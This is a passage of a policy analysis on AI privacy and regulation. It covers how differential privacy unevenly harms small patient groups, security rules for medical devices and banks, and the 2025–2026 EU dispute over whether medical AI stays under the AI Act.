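Differential privacy is the main mathematical protection against leaks from a model. It limits how much any one person's record can affect the result, so that nobody can learn much from the result about whether that person was in the data. Formally, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible results *S*,

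Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

*M* is the training procedure, δ is a small allowance for exceptions, and ε (epsilon) is the privacy parameter, with smaller values meaning stronger privacy. If δ is zero, seeing the model can multiply an attacker's odds of being right about someone's membership in the training data by at most e^ε. The table assumes the attacker initially puts the chance of membership at 50%.

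| ε | Most that the odds can rise | Highest chance the attacker can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 3 | 20 times | 95% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% |

These are worst-case limits, and real attacks may be much less successful. But if a supplier advertises "differential privacy" without giving ε, a hospital has little idea how strong the protection is.

Differential privacy protects patients by adding random noise, which distorts the figures for small groups more. Suppose a hospital publishes the number of missed strokes in each group of patients, with enough noise to give ε = 0.1. Each published count will typically be wrong by about ten. That error changes the miss rate by 0.1 percentage points in a group of 10,000 stroke patients, but by 20 points in a group of 50, which makes the smaller group's figure useless.

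DPSGD, the usual method for training a model privately, also harms some groups more than others. It limits how strongly each record can pull the model in its own direction, then adds noise. In a hypothetical batch of 100 scans, 95 ordinary ones each pull with a strength of 1, and five unusual ones, which the model gets badly wrong, each pull with a strength of 10. The unusual scans supply 50 of the 145 units of pull, or 34%. If the developer caps every pull at 1, they supply only 5%, so they influence the model much less. Cresswell identifies this uneven effect of the cap as the main reason for the unequal harm.

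A 2019 experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, which Cresswell cites, showed this effect. They trained models to classify faces by gender, with and without differential privacy. The ordinary model was less accurate for Black faces than for white ones, and differential privacy widened the gap. Under-represented groups also lost the most accuracy in other tasks.

Cresswell also reports that capping makes predicted probabilities less reliable, which would undermine decision thresholds in both sectors.

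Cresswell uses a fictional case to show how a bank could make a model unfair without noticing when it adds privacy protection. The bank's compliance team finds a credit card model fair, and its privacy team then asks for more protection. The developers retrain the model with DPSGD and the privacy team approves it, but nobody repeats the fairness test. Months later, the bank discovers that the new model puts women at a severe disadvantage. To catch the problem earlier, the bank only had to run its fairness measures again after retraining.

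A large lender can probably tolerate the accuracy lost by adding noise for privacy more easily than a hospital can. Among millions of loans, even a small group may have enough records for a model to learn its patterns despite the noise. A hospital may have only 40 scans from patients with an unusual condition. Those patients are often the easiest to identify, so they need privacy most, but they also have the most to lose from a less accurate model. Removing their records doesn't solve the problem, because other people then become the easiest to identify.

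If a model never leaves the hospital and few people can use it, tight access controls may protect patients with less loss of accuracy than differential privacy. The case for differential privacy is stronger when a company sells the model widely or lets strangers query it.

### Rules for devices and rules for banks

Since 2023, American law has required the maker of a medical device that can connect to the internet to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws and a list of the device's software components. The maker must supply patches on a reasonable regular cycle, and as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks. A change that only strengthens security usually doesn't need a new FDA review, but the maker must still check that the device works.

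The EU's medical device regulation is less specific and sets no timetable for patches. Makers must develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security, and tell hospitals what protection their networks need. They must also protect devices, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop them working as intended.

Both systems treat harm to patients as the main danger. Stolen records are mostly a matter for privacy law.

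The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, places its requirements on the organisation. It covers 20 kinds of financial firm, including banks and insurers, but not the treasury of an ordinary company. Firms must manage their technology risks, test their defences and keep a register of technology suppliers. They must send a first report of a major incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. The largest firms must also hire testers to imitate real attackers, normally at least every three years.

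DORA treats interrupted services as the main harm, especially when the interruption could spread. It focuses most on "critical or important" functions, whose failure would seriously damage a firm's finances, services or legal compliance. In a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Bank of England, FCA and Treasury Raise Alarm Over Frontier AI*, British authorities list similar threats to firms' soundness, customers, market integrity and financial stability.

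Each approach misses something that the other covers. DORA lets European authorities directly oversee the most important technology suppliers, whereas Chase and colleagues complain that nobody regulates the cloud providers on which medical devices depend. European hospitals have security duties under a general law, NIS2, but a device maker can't stop a hospital's network from failing. But if someone tampered with a loan model and it wrongly refused 200 people, that might not count as a major incident under DORA, while a detector that missed 200 strokes would clearly be a safety problem.

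DORA also doesn't resolve the patching dilemma. It requires firms to test and approve changes to their systems, and the ESRB acknowledges that such rules can slow defenders down. The ESRB also says the register of suppliers may miss dependencies further down the chain, such as free software that many suppliers use.

### What to protect first

For the stroke detector, the hospital should first ensure that the right scan reaches the software and the right alert reaches the specialist. A visible failure is much less dangerous than an unnoticed one, because radiologists who know the detector is off can read every scan in the usual order. The hospital therefore needs a clear warning when the software stops, a way to work without the supplier's cloud, and regular practice at doing so. Protecting patient records comes second, because their theft can cause lasting harm but rarely causes immediate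 deaths.

The lender should first protect the accuracy of the loan model's data. False or altered data can lead the lender to make bad loans or wrongly refuse applicants, and may cause the next version of the model to repeat those mistakes. Protecting applicants' records is almost as important, since a thief can use them to borrow in other people's names. Keeping the model running matters less, because most applicants can wait a day for a decision.

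The treasurer should protect the company's payments before the forecast itself. A rival who saw the forecast might gain some advantage in a negotiation, but someone who could alter it and trigger automatic transfers might empty the account. Besides a daily limit on automatic payments, the company should require a second person to approve large ones, which would help even if the attacker fully controlled the model.

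## The European dispute over medical AI, 2025 to 2026

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed taking medical devices out of most of the AI Act. Since then, it has been unclear which EU laws will apply to the makers of products such as stroke detectors. The dispute over the proposal allows a direct comparison of general and sector-specific rules, because the two sides are arguing about the same products and largely accept the same requirements. They disagree about which law should contain those requirements, when they should take effect, and who should check compliance.

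### Section A and Section B

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. Section A contains the laws on medical devices, toys, lifts and several other products. A company that puts high-risk AI in one of these products must meet the AI Act's requirements as well as the product law. Section B contains the laws on cars, aircraft and ships' equipment, among others. AI in these products can still be classified as high-risk, but the Act's requirements for high-risk AI don't apply to it until the EU writes them into the product law.

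The product laws for medical devices are the MDR and, for tests on samples such as blood, the IVDR. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that AI is high-risk if it is a device, or a safety component of one, and a notified body must check the device. The stroke detector, in class IIb, meets both conditions, but most class I software doesn't.

Under Article 43(3) of the Act, the maker of a device covered by Section A follows the usual procedure for devices, and the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of it, so the maker doesn't go through two complete approvals. The notified body must first show that it is competent to assess AI.

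### Two laws at once

Lawmakers have been dealing with the question in both the "AI omnibus", which amends the AI Act, and a separate revision of the MDR and IVDR.

| Date | Event | Where it puts medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the AI omnibus | Section A |
| 16 December 2025 | The Commission proposes the device revision | Section B |
| 26 March 2026 | Parliament votes to move every law in Section A to Section B | Section B |
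| 7 May 2026 | Parliament and the national governments agree on the omnibus | Section A |
| 27 July 2026 | The omnibus takes effect | Section A |
| 3 December 2026 | Parliament's health committee votes on the device revision | Probably Section B |

The Commission made two conflicting proposals less than a month apart. In November it defended the AI Act as a general law and asked only for more time, according to the *AI Digital Health Newsletter* of MedTech Europe, the device makers' trade association. In December it proposed moving devices to Section B to prevent overlaps. A passage of the December proposal, reproduced in a set of amendments by the doctors' association CPME, adds that the Commission "may" set AI requirements for devices "where needed". The Commission could therefore fill the gap left by the move, but would not have to.

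Parliament went further in March, voting to remove everything from Section A. An observer quoted by Medical Device Network welcomed the move for devices but expected a "disorderly transition" before anyone saw the benefits.

The national governments, which negotiate as the Council, wanted to keep both sets of requirements for medical devices. A negotiating session on 28 April failed, and Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes the delay to disagreements over Annex I. The agreement of 7 May mostly followed the governments' position. It moved machinery to Section B but kept medical devices in Section A. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the Omnibus took effect on 27 July.

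Device makers did get an extra year. Their duties under the Act now start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The final text, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also contains several measures against duplication:

- The Commission's new power to limit duplicate duties covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, but only if overall protection doesn't fall. It must use the power by 2 August 2027.
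- By 1 August 2027 it should publish guidance on fitting the AI requirements into a company's existing risk and quality systems.
- It must ask the standards bodies for standards that cover the AI Act and the product laws together.

If the Commission uses all the time it has, makers will learn which duties they can drop exactly a year before those duties begin.

Many devices will be exempt from the duties for longer. If a maker sells even one unit of a model before August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements unless the design changes significantly. A company could launch a stroke detector in July 2028 and sell it for years, but if it substantially retrained the detector to work with a new make of scanner, it might have to meet every requirement at once. The rule spares makers from reapplying for old products, but it also discourages them from improving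 those products.

### The health committee's vote

The May agreement didn't end the dispute, because the December proposal was still under consideration. MedTech Europe told members in *MedTech Monthly June 2026* (2026) that it would keep making its case during the revision of the device rules. In September the German testing companies' association warned health ministers of a "Sektor-Exit" (sector exit) for devices alongside the reform (TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026)).

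Parliament's health committee voted on the revision on 3 December. According to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, it largely kept the Commission's proposal and added some changes. On the same day, TÜV-Verband said that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Both accounts make it likely that the committee kept the move to Section B, but they don't show whether it attached conditions, such as a deadline for replacement rules, which would matter as much as the move itself.

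The committee's text is not law. The whole Parliament planned to vote in early 2027, and the national governments must agree on their own position before they can negotiate with Parliament. The committee's lead negotiator, Oliver Schenk, said in July that he expected talks to begin at the end of 2026 or in early 2027 at the latest, as Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Neufassung der EU-Medizinprodukteverordnung* (2026) reports.

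The governments may defend Section A less firmly this time. The Council of the EU's June progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), records that several governments supported the Commission's plan to limit the AI Act's role for devices. Some also wanted to expand the Commission's proposed powers to set AI requirements in device law. The governments had insisted on keeping devices in Section A only a month earlier, when negotiating the other law.

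Until the negotiations end, manufacturers of medical AI have to prepare for requirements that may never apply to them. The start-up association EAIF estimated that companies need about a year to implement new standards. If that is right, they would have to begin by August 2027, quite possibly before the negotiators finish.

### Is there a double assessment?

Industry's main complaint is that makers have to prove the same thing twice. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. The MDR already requires its maker to show that the software works on patients and to monitor it after sale. MedTech Europe says a separate route for the AI would repeat these steps "without adding a single meaningful patient safety check".

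DIGITALEUROPE's *Q&A* (2026), from a trade association for technology companies, puts it more strongly, describing two separate assessments of the same product that "cannot be merged into one". But a few pages later it explains that Article 43(3) puts both sets of requirements into one procedure. The claim of two separate assessments is therefore exaggerated, at least for a maker whose notified body can do both.

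A narrower complaint still holds. The notified body has to check both lists in full, even where they overlap, and the two laws sometimes use the same word differently. DIGITALEUROPE notes that "risk" means something different under the MDR than under the AI Act. A maker might have to assess the same fault once as a danger to health and again as a threat to people's rights.

The July text could fix much of this, since the Commission can now lift duties that really are duplicates. Taylor Wessing notes that manufacturers must comply with both laws until the Commission does so. Moving devices to Section B would be a more thorough fix, but it would also remove duties that aren't duplicates, unless they were restored.

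### Twenty notified bodies out of 44

Industry also doubts that there will be enough notified bodies. DIGITALEUROPE cites a figure from TEAM-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, showing that only about 20 of 44 plan to seek designation under the AI Act. A manufacturer whose notified body isn't designated under the Act would need to switch to one that is or hire it as a second body, and couldn't legally sell the product if it could do neither.

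The total of 44 notified bodies may be outdated or incomplete, since the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2017/745 and (EU) 2017/746* (2025) counts 51 for the MDR and 19 for the IVDR. If seven are missing, the share planning to apply could be anywhere from 39% to 53%. The figure also predates the May agreement, so any notified body that expected devices to leave Section A had a good reason not to apply.

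The share of the work that the willing notified bodies already do matters more than their number. Suppose makers submit 1,000 AI devices a year. If the 20 willing bodies are the large ones and already handle 800 of these, taking on the other 200 would increase their work by a quarter, which would be a nuisance. If all 44 bodies handle equal shares, the 20 handle only about 455, and taking on the rest would more than double their work, which might keep useful devices off the market.

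Lawmakers tried to ease the shortage in the omnibus. A notified body will be able to apply for designation under both laws at once, if the product law provides for this. According to the introductory part of the regulation, notified bodies for devices can also assess AI under certain conditions for 18 months after the regulation took effect. But that period ends in late January 2028, about six months before the duties begin, so it helps only makers who apply early.

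Moving devices to Section B would make the separate designation unnecessary, but it wouldn't increase the number of people who can judge whether training data are good enough. Notified bodies would still need these experts if device law eventually required the same checks. If they could do without the experts, the checks would probably be weaker.

DIGITALEUROPE's third argument is about missing standards. In some sectors, a company can certify its own product if it follows the official standards, so without AI standards it has to pay an outside assessor. This is a problem for some products, but it hardly affects medical devices, because a device is high-risk under the AI Act only if it already needs an outside assessor, called a notified body. The maker of a stroke detector would have to pay one even if the standards existed. Late standards still hurt the maker, because neither it nor the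 assessor can be sure what counts as good enough.

### How long would the gap last?

Opponents of the move rely on TÜV AI.Lab's finding that 11 of the 12 sector laws contain no AI-specific requirements, and on its forecast of a five- to ten-year gap. The TIC Council, which represents testing and certification companies, predicted the same gap. *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), from the health campaign group Health Action International, warned before the March vote that AI devices would keep the label "high-risk" without "meaningful high-risk obligations". In April, BEUC and CPME were among 32 organisations that signed an open letter against the move.

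DIGITALEUROPE replies that the count of 11 in 12 describes the current laws, and that the Commission would add AI requirements to each of them after the move. It also argues that TÜV AI.Lab's timetable is based on passing a full new law for every sector. The Commission could instead use delegated acts, which are detailed rules that it adopts itself under powers from Parliament and the governments. These are much faster, so DIGITALEUROPE expects any extra delay to be "negligible".

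The reply about the count is correct, but it depends on the Commission adding the requirements. DIGITALEUROPE cites cars and aircraft as examples of Section B working well, and says nobody in those industries complains of inconsistent AI rules. That may be because few such rules exist there yet. In July 2026, almost two years after the AI Act took effect, the European Parliament and Council of the EU wrote that the laws in Section B "will, in due course, incorporate" matching requirements. They also had to correct the Act's aviation provisions, because the original version had not covered all the relevant powers.

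Machinery is a better precedent. When lawmakers moved it to Section B, they required the Commission to write the AI requirements into machinery law and have them apply by 2 August 2028, the same day as the duties for devices. Manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards until machinery has its own, so on paper the move creates no gap.

Devices would need similar terms, which the December proposal doesn't include. If the device revision becomes law at the end of 2027 and the Commission then takes two years, as long as it has for machinery, the AI requirements for devices would start around the beginning of 2030, about 17 months later than under Section A. That gap is far shorter than the testing companies' five to ten years, but it isn't negligible. DIGITALEUROPE made its prediction about the March plan, which would have started the clock in 2026. If the Commission decided that no requirements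 were "needed", the gap would never close.

Another weakness of Parliament's March text was its clause that sector rules "shall not go beyond" the AI Act's requirements. DIGITALEUROPE cites this clause as a safeguard against rules diverging between sectors. It would prevent the Commission from making device rules stricter than the Act, but would still let it make them weaker.

### What the device regulation leaves out

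Checking which of the AI Act's duties the MDR already covers in substance is more useful than arguing about how many laws mention AI, as both sides tend to do.

| Duty in the AI Act | What the MDR already requires | What the MDR leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | A full system for risks to patients and users | Harm to people's rights, such as discrimination that injures nobody |
| Data governance and bias | Clinical evidence that suits the intended patients | An express duty to examine the training data for bias and gaps |
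| Documentation | A technical file with the design and test results | Details of how the maker collected and labelled training data |
| Logging | No general duty | Automatic records of what the system did |
| Information for hospitals | Instructions with the purpose, performance and remaining risks | Little, apart from advice on interpreting AI output |
| Human oversight | A design that makes mistakes in use less likely | Express duties to let people override the system and to guard against relying on it too much |
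| Accuracy, robustness and security | Reliable performance and information security | Attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with training data |
| Monitoring after sale | Incident reports and regular reviews | Little |

The MDR has strong requirements on safety but weak ones on fairness, logging and oversight. This is unsurprising, since its drafters had to write rules for plasters, pacemakers and hip implants as well as software.

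Data governance may be the most important gap. Suppose a company trains a stroke detector on scans from three hospitals that treat very few patients under 50. Under the MDR, a careful notified body might notice that the evidence doesn't match the intended patients and ask for more. Under the AI Act, the company itself must look for missing patient groups in its data and address the problem. A good assessor could reach the same result under either law, but the MDR leaves more to the assessor's judgment. The FDA's special controls for stroke triage software show that a device law can be more specific.

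Without a logging duty, a hospital may also lack the records it needs to count missed strokes or notice slower reading by radiologists.

The AI Act places duties on hospitals as well as makers. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system's performance and keep its logs for at least six months. The MDR requires much less of hospitals. Under Section B, the Article 26 duties would disappear unless lawmakers put them somewhere else, and there is little sign that they plan to. The list of requirements that the Commission must copy into machinery law doesn't include Article 26, and the passage in the December proposal mentions only the technical requirements for the system. For a stroke detector, losing these duties could matter more than losing any of the makers' duties, because its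 safety depends on how quickly a radiologist reads the other scans.

Section B might also make it harder to test for bias. The omnibus added Article 4a to the AI Act, which lets makers of high-risk AI use sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias, if no other data will do and they delete it afterwards. Article 4a isn't among the few articles that apply to products in Section B. On a literal reading, a device maker that wanted to check its detector for racial bias would need another legal basis for using this data, such as patients' consent.

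Some medical software might stay under the Act even if the MDR moved to Section B. Annex III, the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, includes systems for triaging emergency patients. IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* notes that this list may cover some medical devices. A stroke detector that prioritises scans for specialist review could plausibly be one of them. If so, lawyers could argue for years about whether the move had released it from the Act.

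### Who gains from each outcome

MedTech Europe and DIGITALEUROPE represent companies that would save money by dealing with one law, though this financial interest doesn't make their complaints false. The cost probably burdens small companies most. According to the Commission, about 90% of Europe's medical technology companies are small or medium-sized.

DIGITALEUROPE accuses the testing companies of defending a system that "guarantees a stream of mandatory third-party assessments". But for medical devices, the assessments are mandatory under both options. The AI Act would make each one longer and more expensive, so the companies still have a financial interest, but a smaller one than the accusation suggests. If the extra work were very profitable, presumably more than 20 notified bodies would want it.

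The doctors' and consumer groups don't sell assessments or devices. Doctors do have a stake, though. They may be held responsible for a mistake that began with the software, so they gain from any law that makes companies disclose a system's limits. The European hospital federation, HOPE, joined CPME in defending the AI Act as a source of clarity, even though the Act would give hospitals more work.

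### Claims that somebody could check

Much of this dispute is about facts that nobody has collected. For example, MedTech Europe claims that the AI Act adds no meaningful safety check. Researchers could test this by searching the files of 50 AI devices that notified bodies have approved under the MDR for each item in the right-hand column of the table. The Act would add mostly paperwork if 45 of the 50 makers had already examined their training data for bias and reported results by patient group, but it would add a real check if only ten had. The files are confidential, so notified bodies would have to cooperate, but the Commission could ask them to before it decides in 2027 which duties to limit.

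The capacity problem can also be measured. TEAM-NB could publish how many AI devices each notified body assesses and how long makers wait, instead of how many bodies intend to apply.

The predictions about delay can be checked against what happens with machinery. If the Commission's rules for machinery apply by August 2028 and match the AI Act's requirements, the forecast of a five-to-ten-year gap will look far too pessimistic for any sector whose law sets a deadline. If the rules arrive late or leave out data governance, the doctors and consumer groups will have been right to distrust the same promise for medical devices. Negotiators on the device revision will probably have to decide before the outcome for machinery is known.
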